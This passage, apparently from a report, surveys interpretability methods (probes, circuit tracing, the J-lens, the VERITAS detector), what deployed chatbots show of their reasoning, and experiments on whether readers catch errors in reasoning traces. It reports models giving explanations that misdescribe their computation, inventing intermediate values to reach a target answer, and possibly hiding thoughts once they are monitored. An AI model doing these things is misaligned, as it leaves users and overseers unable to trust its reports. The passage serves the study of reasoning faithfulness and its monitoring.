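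Even an accurate probe of this kind shows which answer the model is leaning towards but not why. One question was about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe predicted option B, which follows the rules of the older Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent. At step 38, the difference between the versions appeared in the trace, and both the trace and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Until then, the model was probably leaning towards B because of a false premise about the version, but the probe's output was only a letter. Someone would have to know both versions of Python to infer the premise from it.

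A probe for the premise itself would look more like the method that Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, call Concept Walk. They averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over unsafe requests to a music assistant and over matching safe ones, and took the difference as a direction for safety:

v = mean(unsafe) − mean(safe).

They then measured how closely the activations aligned with v at each step of a trace, including steps where the text didn't mention safety. When they inserted a flawed step, the alignment shifted for many steps if the answer depended on the reasoning, and only briefly otherwise. Using gross and net incomes in place of unsafe and safe requests would give a direction for the tenant's premise. But the results so far cover only one concept in one small model, with synthetic requests.

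This approach also requires someone to name the concept in advance, so a researcher who never thought about tax would not build the probe. Even with a probe, the researcher might find nothing if the model never distinguished pay before tax from pay after tax, because the activations would then contain no premise about net pay. A researcher could check whether the model makes this distinction by comparing its activations for three versions of the prompt, which give the income as before tax, as after tax, or without specifying.

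### Interventions and circuit tracing

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. If the tenant mentions her payslip, a probe might infer from this word that the income is before tax, even though the model's answer depends only on the two figures. To find out, researchers intervene, which means that they alter the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Let v be the direction from gross pay to take-home pay. The researcher replaces h with

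h′ = h − c·v,

where c sets the size of the change, and asks about a rent of 1,000 euros. If the answer switches from yes to no, it probably depended on treating the income as take-home pay. A change of the same size in a random direction should leave the answer alone. Otherwise, the edit may simply have disrupted the model. Li and colleagues used interventions to choose their safety direction, looking for one that stopped the model from refusing unsafe requests while barely affecting safe ones.

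Circuit tracing combines interventions with a map of the computation. In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a team at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates part of the original. In place of neurons, which each take part in many unrelated functions, it has 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas.
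2. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the output.
3. They remove the weak influences and group related features by hand. The result is a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer.
4. They suppress or replace groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an unstated intermediate step helped produce the answer. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the path through Texas was not the only one.

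A medical case is closer to a hidden assumption. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which one further symptom to check for. Claude's most likely reply was visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the most likely reply changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that Claude had also represented. The original reply therefore depended on the suspected diagnosis. Claude then named preeclampsia in its rationale, but someone who saw only the symptom would have needed to know about the condition to guess that Claude suspected it.

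The best-known case is arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of that method in the graph, which contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its data but developed its method of addition separately.

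Both methods give 95, so checking the answer or the explanation would not reveal the difference. This case supports the earlier warning about asking a model what it assumed. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helices. This method also differs from carrying the 1, but the finding doesn't show how these models would describe it.

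Circuit tracing has also helped explain two failures from earlier sections. Claude has features associated with questioning the premise of a request or saying that it lacks information. These features are active by default, but features for familiar people and topics suppress them. In one case, Claude credited a researcher with a well-known paper that other people had written, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed the features that would have led it to decline. Its hidden assumption was roughly that it knew enough about the researcher to answer. In another case, Claude worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Hint tests can detect this kind of influence only from the model's outputs.

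These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Nobody can interpret the graph's error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier tokens and not others. In one medical case, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether Claude was comparing two diagnoses or reacting to the more dangerous one.

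Not every intervention independently confirms a graph, because the researchers' edit automatically causes some of the predicted changes inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### Turning activations into words

Projections convert activations into a list of words, so nobody has to choose a concept beforehand. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe how it works. Researchers run the model on ordinary text and measure how a small change in a token's activations at layer ℓ would alter the final-layer activations of that token and later ones. They average this effect over many tokens and texts:

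J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the token and t′ a position at or after it. To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and convert the result into scores for the vocabulary, as the model does at its last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top-ranked tokens as those the model is poised to write. If "net" appeared in the list for the tenant's "3,600", it would be a clue to the premise even if nobody had thought to test for it. However, each entry is a single token, so "take-home pay" cannot be an entry.

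Gurnee and colleagues report that a few such words at a time can approximate an activation, and that the model can report the content these words capture and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place this content in a band of intermediate layers. Both titles draw a comparison with theories of consciousness, but the lens's ability to expose a premise does not depend on that comparison.

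The lens replaces a complicated computation with a single linear map. Yan and colleagues at Alibaba show that the average effect is the best such map if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which real activations do only approximately. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the error was large in early layers and shrank towards the output, which may explain why the lens fails early in the model. A premise that influences the answer only in those early layers might never appear in the word list.

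Yan and colleagues also counted the combinations of layer and token where the lens's top ten words included a relevant intermediate concept. The average across six tasks was 18.7, rising to 22.1 when they built the lens from only the strongest fifth of the effects between tokens. These are counts, not percentages, and they don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how often the lens would miss a concept altogether or suggest one that played no part. The researchers tried to separate broader concepts from simple predictions of the next word, but removing each token's effect on its own output weakened both. If "affordable" appears in the tenant's list, it may be a premise behind the answer or just a word the model is about to write.

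### Detecting unfaithful traces with VERITAS

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to build a detector called VERITAS. They took pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and divided each trace into five phases. For every layer and phase, they calculated the average difference in activations between the two and found the words closest to it. For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations align with these words, where in the model and the trace they align, and how the alignment changes. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

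The tests covered 1,016 traces from BonaFide, which uses misleading hints, and 1,304 expert-labelled traces from FaithCoT-Bench. VERITAS read the activations of either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average balanced accuracy over five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on faithful traces and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
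|---|---|---|
| Language model judging the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Probe on the last token of the trace | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| Tracking the answer's probability along the trace | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.62 on biomedical questions to 0.88 on BonaFide. The abstract reports a 16.0 percent gain over probes, which is relative and equals about 10 percentage points. It also reports a 28.4 percent gain over the language model judge, but the gain calculated from the table's averages is about 38 percent, or 20 points.

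Some of this advantage may come from weak comparisons. The judges were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On BonaFide, a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, which a more capable judge could probably tell from the text. Wang and colleagues report the best-scoring configuration of VERITAS, while the probes used one fixed layer. On FaithCoT-Bench, where 29 percent of traces were unfaithful, VERITAS had an average accuracy of 0.72 with Qwen. If it was equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful traces, about half of its warnings would be false alarms. When Wang and colleagues applied VERITAS unchanged to a different part of that benchmark, it kept 88 to 90 percent of its accuracy, which would put it at about 0.64.

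VERITAS labels whole traces, and the tests don't show that it can identify the step where a trace becomes unfaithful. The words it relies on, such as "text", "provided" and "assess", describe a style of reasoning rather than a premise. At best, the tenant would learn that the trace was suspect, but not that the model had ignored tax.

A more basic limitation is that the activations usually come from a different model than the one that wrote the trace. Wang and colleagues fed finished traces from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others into Qwen and Llama. If the original model left a premise out of the text, the second model can't recover it, though it might make the same assumption itself. The results therefore show that unfaithful traces produce a detectable pattern in a model that reads them. Wang and colleagues also report no intervention to test whether this pattern affects an answer.

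### Reasoning that never becomes text

Every model does some of its reasoning in activations, as Claude did when it got from Dallas to Austin. Some experimental models carry this further and replace the written trace. Normally, a model turns its final-layer activations into a token, writes it, and reads it back as the next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues described a model called Coconut that skips the token and feeds the activations straight back in:

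next input = h_final.

The model can repeat this several times before it starts to write. A single state can combine several possible next steps, whereas a written step would commit the model to one.

A user of such a model has no reasoning trace to read. They can examine only the prompt, the answer, any explanation the model writes afterwards, and its answers to altered questions, such as one about a rent of 1,000 euros. METR's argument that difficult reasoning has to appear in the trace would no longer hold, because the model could work through several steps without writing them down.

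Researchers with access to the activations could still examine them. In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, the problem required multiplying 3 by 3 by 60. When the first internal state was converted into words, the most likely words were "180" and "9", which are both partial products. Such a reading could reveal a wrong number, but it would not show whether the model treated "3,600" as gross or net. The J-lens might also be less accurate here, because it averages over ordinary text, in which every input corresponds to a token.

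### Access and skill

All these methods need the model's activations, which ordinary chat products don't provide. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer and anyone it gives access can measure the activations. Open-weight models are available to everyone, but DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs specialised hardware. A technically skilled user could run Qwen3-4B on a good home computer, but the measurements would apply to Qwen3-4B, not to the commercial chatbot that answered the tenant.

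Interpreting the output takes further skill. Lindsey and colleagues published the interactive graphs they use themselves, but warn that the interface is complex and takes time to learn. They also caution that their medical examples don't justify trusting a model's answers without a human expert. None of this work tested whether a lay reader could use a graph, a probe or a word list to spot a false premise.

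*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Yida Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that shows users probe-based estimates of the model's assumptions about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can also intervene by changing these values with a control and see how the replies differ. They can check these assumptions without expertise because they know the truth about themselves. But the designers had to choose the four attributes in advance, so the dashboard would not show the tenant that the model had mistaken her gross pay for her take-home pay.

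## What deployed products show of the reasoning

The dashboard was a research prototype. In ordinary products, users can read only the reasoning the provider chooses to display. If the tenant's trace contains "assuming this is her net salary", she can catch the mistake only if the product shows her those words and she reads them.

### What each product displays

In the Claude app, an expandable section labelled "Thinking" appears above the reply. According to Anthropic's help page *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, users who click on it see a summary of the reasoning. Occasionally the text breaks off with a message that the rest is unavailable, because Anthropic's safety systems flagged something in it as potentially harmful.

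Some people use Claude through other companies' software, which connects to the model through a developer interface (API). No API setting returns the full reasoning trace, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Developers can request a summary, but Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models send none by default. Users therefore see no reasoning unless the developer requests the summary and displays it. Anthropic also warns that several recent models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in their replies.

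Google similarly provides summaries of what it calls the model's raw thoughts through the Gemini API, and only to developers who switch them on. It began showing reasoning in the Gemini app with an early experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Nerdschalk's *Google Gemini app gets a ‘thinking’ AI model that shows its work* described what the app showed as the step-by-step thought process, which leaves open whether users saw the full trace or a shortened one. The app may have changed since.

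The evidence on ChatGPT's display is old too. In February 2025, OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that "these aren't the raw CoTs" (chains of thought), in a post reproduced in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). iClarified described the new display as a summary. OpenAI later took the same position on its API. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how others can return the raw reasoning of its open-weight models, but adds that OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this "for the time being".

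DeepSeek is the exception because its API returns the chain of thought itself next to the answer, with thinking on by default, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* noted in February 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 also showed users its thought process.

| Product | Reasoning available | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
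| ChatGPT | Summary | Mezha.Media, February 2025 |
| Claude app | Summary, after a click | Anthropic, undated, as of 2 December 2026 |
| Claude API | Summary on request, nothing by default on recent models | Anthropic, undated, as of 25 November 2026 |
| Gemini app | Step-by-step reasoning, possibly shortened | Nerdschalk, undated |
| Gemini API | Summary on request | Google, undated, as of 6 September 2026 |
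| DeepSeek-R1 | Thought process | eWeek, February 2025 |
| DeepSeek API | Full trace by default | DeepSeek, undated, as of 25 August 2026 |

If the tenant uses Claude, and probably if she uses ChatGPT, she can't read the full trace, which may contain the words "net salary". If she uses DeepSeek, those words are more likely to appear on her screen, but possibly among thousands of others.

### Why companies withhold the full trace

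Anthropic once did the opposite, showing users the raw thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it released the model in February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that this let users understand and check answers more easily, and let researchers look for contradictions between what the model thought and what it told the user.

The same post also listed several drawbacks:

- The thinking sounds impersonal and includes wrong or half-formed ideas, because Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to it.
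- The thinking may not be faithful.
- People could study the thinking to find ways around the model's safeguards.
- More speculatively, a model that learned in training that its thoughts would be on display might begin to hide some of them.

Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show reasoning in later models. By January 2026, customers using Claude 4 models through Amazon's cloud service had to contact their account team for the full output, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic's current API documentation says the reasoning is summarised for "preventing misuse", but doesn't specify the misuse.

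When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on its reasoning. He objected that hiding how a model had evaluated his prompts was a big step backwards for developers. DeepSeek, by contrast, told users in an earlier API guide that they could "view, display, and distill" the chain of thought, where distilling means using it to train another model.

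These reasons may justify withholding the full trace, but they don't justify leaving an assumption out of the summary. A line such as "assumed that 3,600 euros is take-home pay" would give a competitor almost nothing to train on and wouldn't help anyone get around a safeguard. The doubt about faithfulness is more relevant, since a listed assumption might not be the one that led to the answer, but that doubt applies to everything else in the summary too.

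Withholding the trace makes a model's behaviour harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs works far less well than monitoring its chain of thought. The tests used monitors that looked for particular behaviour, so they don't show how much a lay reader would gain from reading the full trace.

Some readers would want a summary even if they could see the whole trace. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which develops a tool for finding errors in traces, several participants complained that the traces were too long and had no summary. One participant looked for key assumptions and results, another first judged whether the plan was reasonable, and a third watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. A summary of only the plan would suit the second participant but not the first.

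### How a summary can lose an assumption

According to Anthropic, a separate model writes the summaries of Claude's thinking. The model that did the thinking never receives the summary, so the summary can't affect its answer. Anthropic says the process preserves the "key ideas", but does not name the summarising model or publish its instructions. With some older Claude models, the first few lines of the displayed text are more detailed than the rest. An assumption about pay might remain in those lines only because models often interpret the question at the start.

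Google can send summaries of a model's reasoning in instalments while the model is still thinking, but Google doesn't explain in its guide how it decides what to keep. In 2025, iClarified reported, OpenAI said that o3-mini could "think freely" and then organise its thoughts.

The instructions matter a great deal. Researchers who summarise traces for other purposes have published theirs, and these differ in what they ask the summariser to keep. Suppose the tenant's full trace reads:

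"She earns 3,600 a month. That could be before tax, in which case the limit would be lower. Assuming this is her net salary, a third is 1,200. The rent is 1,200, so it fits."

The summaries below are made-up examples of what each set of instructions might produce.

- *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) asks for the most important conclusion of each block of reasoning, with any relevant numbers. The result could be "3,600 / 3 = 1,200, so the rent is within the limit."
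- *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asks for key events and outcomes in under 100 words. This could give "Compared the rent with the monthly income and found that it was exactly a third."
- *MEMENTO* (2026) asks for definitions, assumptions, separate cases and important rejected attempts, in about a tenth of the original length. This could give "Income 3,600, assumed net; if gross, limit lower; 3,600 / 3 = 1,200; rent fits."

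Only the last summary would alert the tenant to the assumption. A checker who compared the first two with the trace would find no false statements, but they leave out the assumption because they cover only conclusions and events.

The summaries in *MEMENTO* serve as the model's own memory, which is probably why they keep assumptions. To continue from a summary, the model needs a record of what its results depend on. The tenant needs the same information, but a summary written to give her a general idea of the reasoning can omit it. The *MEMENTO* instructions also forbid the summariser to correct mistakes. This rule would be sensible for public summaries too, because a summariser that corrected a step without marking the change would show the tenant better reasoning than the model had used.

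Outsiders can't check a closed model's summaries against its full traces, but they can do this with open-weight models. *R3* (2025), which trains models to grade other models' answers, shortened DeepSeek-R1's traces by removing "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops". Human annotators gave 84 of the shortened traces an average of 2.8 out of 3 for faithfulness to the original. This shows that a model can shorten a trace without distorting it much. But a single faithfulness score doesn't show whether the shortened traces kept the original's assumptions, doubts or abandoned approaches. A passage that raises doubt about whether 3,600 is gross or net, but doesn't change the reasoning that follows, could easily look like a redundant loop.

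Some evidence suggests that summaries lose doubts. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) examined model-written summaries of conversations in which something was still ambiguous. Only 37.5 percent of the summaries preserved the ambiguity, and the rest presented it as settled. Five percent contained a wrong interpretation. These were summaries of dialogue, not of reasoning traces, so the rates may not apply to the text that Claude or Gemini displays.

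A summary that omits the model's doubt is less harmful to the tenant than one that omits the premise. If the summary turns "assuming this is her net salary" into "her net salary is 3,600", she won't learn that the model was guessing, but she can still see the word "net" and check it against her payslip. If the summary reads "compared the rent with the monthly income", she has no stated premise to check.

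A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether summaries preserve hidden assumptions. Researchers could collect open-weight models' reasoning traces that state a known false assumption, have several models summarise them under different instructions, and count how often the summaries include the assumption. They could count doubts and abandoned approaches separately. The results would not apply exactly to commercial products, because the providers' summarisers might behave differently.

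If the trace never stated the premise, the summarising model might still add "of her take-home pay", and the tenant would see the right warning only by luck.

### How often people open the reasoning

Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) in April 2026 that the tool now hides the thinking "since most people don't look at it". Hiding it also speeds up responses, because Anthropic doesn't have to produce a summary. Users can turn the summaries back on in a settings file. This is the most direct public statement on the subject, but Cherny gave no figures, and people who use a programming tool may differ from those who ask a chatbot about rent.

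Several developers who replied to bcherny do read the reasoning. One often realises while reading it that the prompt lacked an instruction, and a discovery like that would help the tenant. Another stops Claude when its thinking goes in the wrong direction. A third uses a program that automatically interrupts Claude when certain words, such as "pragmatic", appear in its thinking. But another has often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing. All of them chose to join a discussion about hidden thinking, so their habits are weak evidence of how often ordinary users read it.

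Providers could measure this from their own logs by counting how often users open the panel and how long they keep it open. But an open panel would not prove that anyone had read the reasoning, or that reading it led to a better decision. If a company hides the reasoning because few people look at it, even fewer will look afterwards, so a low rate will partly reflect the company's own design choice. The tenant, who asked a simple question and got a clear "yes", has little reason to open the panel.

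How much a user misses by leaving the reasoning panel closed depends partly on what influenced the answer. In Young's hint tests, when a professor's opinion had swayed the model, words related to the hint appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8 percent of cases. When the hint was the model's own earlier answer, they appeared only in the reasoning in 72.2 percent of cases. Both figures depend on a crude word search. The tests also used full traces, so users who see only a summary may find less.

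## Experiments on whether readers find errors in the reasoning

Users who open the reasoning panel still have to notice what is wrong or missing. Experiments that show people reasoning traces give very different estimates of how often readers do this. The results depend largely on whether the error is written in the trace or is an omission.

### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 online workers in the United States and showed each of them one case. It consisted of an image, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the traces, and the researchers replaced any in which a second model or the human annotators found an error. They left some traces clean and altered the others in one of three ways:

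- **Omission:** they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote such a sentence to deny its main claim, so that it clashed with the rest of the trace.
- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

In the tenant's trace, deleting "assuming this is her net salary" would be an omission. Calling the 3,600 euros pay before tax in one line and take-home pay in the next would be a contradiction. Adding "her payslip shows 3,600 net" would be a hallucination, because she never mentioned a payslip.

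Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Half of the verdicts matched the labels in the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, and the other half contradicted them.

| Trace | Flagged | Flagged, verdict matches label | Flagged, verdict against label | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
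| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The detection rate for omissions was 39.4 percent, but readers also flagged 15.5 percent of the clean traces, so some flags on altered traces probably had nothing to do with the alteration. Suppose a share d of readers notice the omission, and the rest flag the trace as often as they would a clean one. Then

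d + (1 − d) × 0.155 = 0.394,

which gives d = 0.28. The same correction gives 63 percent for contradictions and 60 percent for hallucinations. Even 28 percent may be generous, because participants only had to answer yes or no. Someone who flagged a trace with an omission may have disliked another sentence in it.

Readers raised more flags of every kind when the verdict went against the label, which usually meant they disagreed with the verdict. On clean traces, the share flagged rose from 4 to 27 percent. Some of these false alarms may not be mistakes, because a reader can have good reason to reject the moral judgment a tidy argument reaches. But the increase does mean that readers often use a flag to express disagreement with the conclusion.

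Readers who missed an error gave the trace ratings close to those for clean traces. Across the three kinds of altered trace, their agreement averaged 4.08 and their trust 3.12, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 among readers who flagged the error. Park and colleagues also counted how often readers missed an error and gave an agreement or trust rating of at least 5. They report 27.5 percent for omissions, 14.5 percent for contradictions and 13.0 percent for hallucinations. Their appendix instead gives 42 percent for omissions with a matching verdict and 35 percent for those with an opposing one, which can't average to 27.5. In both versions, the rate is much higher for omissions than for the other two kinds of error.

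"Blind trust", the paper's description of the danger, is too strong for these ratings. Average trust was below the midpoint of the scale even for clean traces. Agreement also does no harm if the verdict is right, and a rating doesn't show what someone would do with the advice.

### The effect of a confident tone

Each trace also came in one of three tones. A hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", a confident one used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", and a neutral one fell in between. Readers flagged 50.4 percent of hedged traces, 47.0 percent of neutral ones and 40.5 percent of confident ones. Tone did not significantly affect agreement or trust.

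These averages appear to include the clean traces, because the average for altered traces alone would be about 58 percent. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as detections. Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that the tone did make readers miss real errors.

The wording of a trace can change even when the model's information about the tenant does not. "She obviously takes home 3,600" contains the same unsupported premise as "she might take home 3,600", but the hedged version gives her a reason to check. In a separate sample of model outputs, roughly 35 to 50 percent contained words that express certainty, and 24 to 48 percent contained hedges.

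### How much a flag tells us

How likely a reader is to be right when flagging an omission depends partly on how common omissions are. Park and colleagues had six models explain their verdicts on 200 scenarios and used GPT-5.2 to label the errors. They report that omissions accounted for 56 to 68 percent of the traces, but also that only 23 percent of GPT-5.2's own traces contained any error. The figures are compatible if 56 to 68 percent is the share of errors that were omissions. In that case, about 13 to 16 percent of GPT-5.2's traces would contain an omission.

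Suppose, as a round figure, that one trace in five has an omission and the other four are clean. With the rates from the experiment,

P(omission | flag) = (0.2 × 0.394) / (0.2 × 0.394 + 0.8 × 0.155) = 0.39,

P(omission | no flag) = (0.2 × 0.606) / (0.2 × 0.606 + 0.8 × 0.845) = 0.15.

If a reader flags a trace, the probability that it omits a premise rises from 20 to 39 percent, but most flagged traces have no missing premise. Without a flag, the probability falls only to 15 percent. If the tenant reads a trace and notices nothing wrong, she has learned very little about whether a premise is missing.

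When asked the same general question as the participants, the six models caught 30 to 68 percent of omissions, compared with 70 to 94 percent of contradictions and 50 to 88 percent of hallucinations. Their verdicts on omissions were also unstable. In a test with five attempts per trace, 58 percent of the omissions were missed every time, while the contradictions were caught every time.

However, the instructions make a large difference. Park and colleagues compared the general question with two other prompts, one defining the three kinds of error and one instructing the model to check for a missing premise. The last two columns below show the results of the same calculation, again with one omission in five traces.

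| Reader | Flags omissions | Flags clean traces | Chance of omission if flagged | Chance of omission if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all verdicts | 39.4% | 15.5% | 39% | 15% |
| People, verdict matches label | 31% | 4% | 66% | 15% |
| People, verdict against label | 48% | 27% | 31% | 15% |
| Model, general question | 31% | 20% | 28% | 18% |
| Model, three errors defined | 79% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
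| Model, told to check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |

A human reader's flag is the strongest evidence of an error when the verdict seems right to the reader. Readers seldom object to reasoning whose conclusion they share, so when they do, they have often found an error. But when readers flag nothing, the probability of an error is 15 percent in all three rows.

Giving models definitions of the kinds of error raised their detection rate for omissions from 31 to 79 percent without increasing false alarms. When told to look specifically for missing premises, they caught a few more but also flagged half of the clean traces. Park and colleagues point out that this is circular, because what the checker catches depends partly on whether the person running it already suspects that kind of error. The experiment did not give people the same definitions, so it is unknown whether they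 would benefit as much.

These probabilities all depend on the assumed rate of omissions. If 60 percent of traces had an omission, as the literal reading of the survey suggests, an unflagged trace would still have a 52 percent chance of containing one.

### When an omission is too obvious to state

These omissions may not all be missed errors, because people often leave out obvious steps, and a reader who fills one in without complaint may be reading well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing sentence too obvious to mention, and they link this to earlier work on enthymemes.

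The design makes the objection fairly strong. Participants could see the image and read the description, so they could quickly recover a deleted sentence that described something visible. The deleted sentences also came from traces that had passed checks for errors, so the missing premises were generally well founded. The experiment therefore tested whether readers notice that a premise is missing, but not whether they would notice if that premise were false.

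Even careful checkers found it hard to decide what counts as an omission. The annotators who screened the clean traces agreed 96.6 percent of the time, but most of their disagreements were about possible omissions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked GPT-5.2's verdicts on those traces, the disagreements were again mainly about whether a step was explicit enough. However, the researchers created omissions by deleting sentences that the verdict relied on, and annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8 percent of a sample of altered traces. Omissions also still strongly predicted misplaced trust after the researchers excluded the borderline cases.

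They reply that a reader who considers a step obvious does not check whether it is justified. That is correct, but how much harm this does depends on the premise. The false premise "The 3,600 is her take-home pay" can seem as obvious to the tenant as the harmless premise that both figures are monthly. A better test would delete true premises from some traces and false ones from others, then ask readers to write down the unstated premises. If readers accepted both kinds equally often, their failure to mention a premise could not be a sign of good judgment.

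### Short traces with errors in the text

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, report much better results. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university courses and tested six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. GPT-5 produced the reasoning traces for arithmetic, factual and logical problems. They kept the 27 of 140 candidate problems that the model answered correctly in all six formats. For nine of these problems, they planted one error in some of the traces. The error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

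Participants chose the step they thought contained the error, "No error" or "I cannot determine". The first column of results counts any response other than "No error" to a flawed trace, and false alarms are the same responses to sound traces. Localization is the share of the steps participants named that did contain the error.

| Format | Noticed an error | Localization | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
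|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| General template, then its use | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
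| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |

Participants noticed that something was wrong 92 to 96 percent of the time in every format, but how often they could locate the error varied by format. Across all flawed traces, including those for which they named no step, participants identified the step with the error in 88 percent of cases with the plain trace and 50 percent with the plan-based one.

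Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred a format that served them worse. The gap in localization is large enough to take seriously, but the rest of the comparison rests on small numbers. The plan-based format won the vote by 13 to 11, and the difference in false alarms is three responses. Participants also rated the plain trace highest for ease of understanding and for willingness to rely on it, so they did not misjudge it altogether.

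Several differences help explain why these readers did so much better than the online workers. The traces averaged about four steps, so they took little effort to check. Participants had to say which step was wrong, which directed their attention to individual steps. They also saw the same problem in all six formats, some sound and some flawed, so they could have caught an error by noticing that one version used a different number from the others. Most of the problems also had definite answers, unlike moral questions.

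The planted errors were also all in the text. None was a missing reasoning step, although participants could choose that answer when describing an error. Park and colleagues' readers flagged contradictions and hallucinations about 27 to 30 percentage points more often than omissions, which indicates how much this matters. Even for errors in the text, their readers' detection rates differed from those in this study by about 25 points. The shorter traces, the kind of problem and the chance to compare versions may account for this difference.

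The high figures would apply to the tenant if the trace included the words "she takes home 3,600 euros" and she had been told to look for a mistake in a few lines. Real traces are often far longer. DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable word problems averaged 54 steps, as described earlier. In the interviews for *When the Chain Breaks*, participants who read long traces complained of abrupt jumps between steps and resorted to web searches or their own knowledge to check them.

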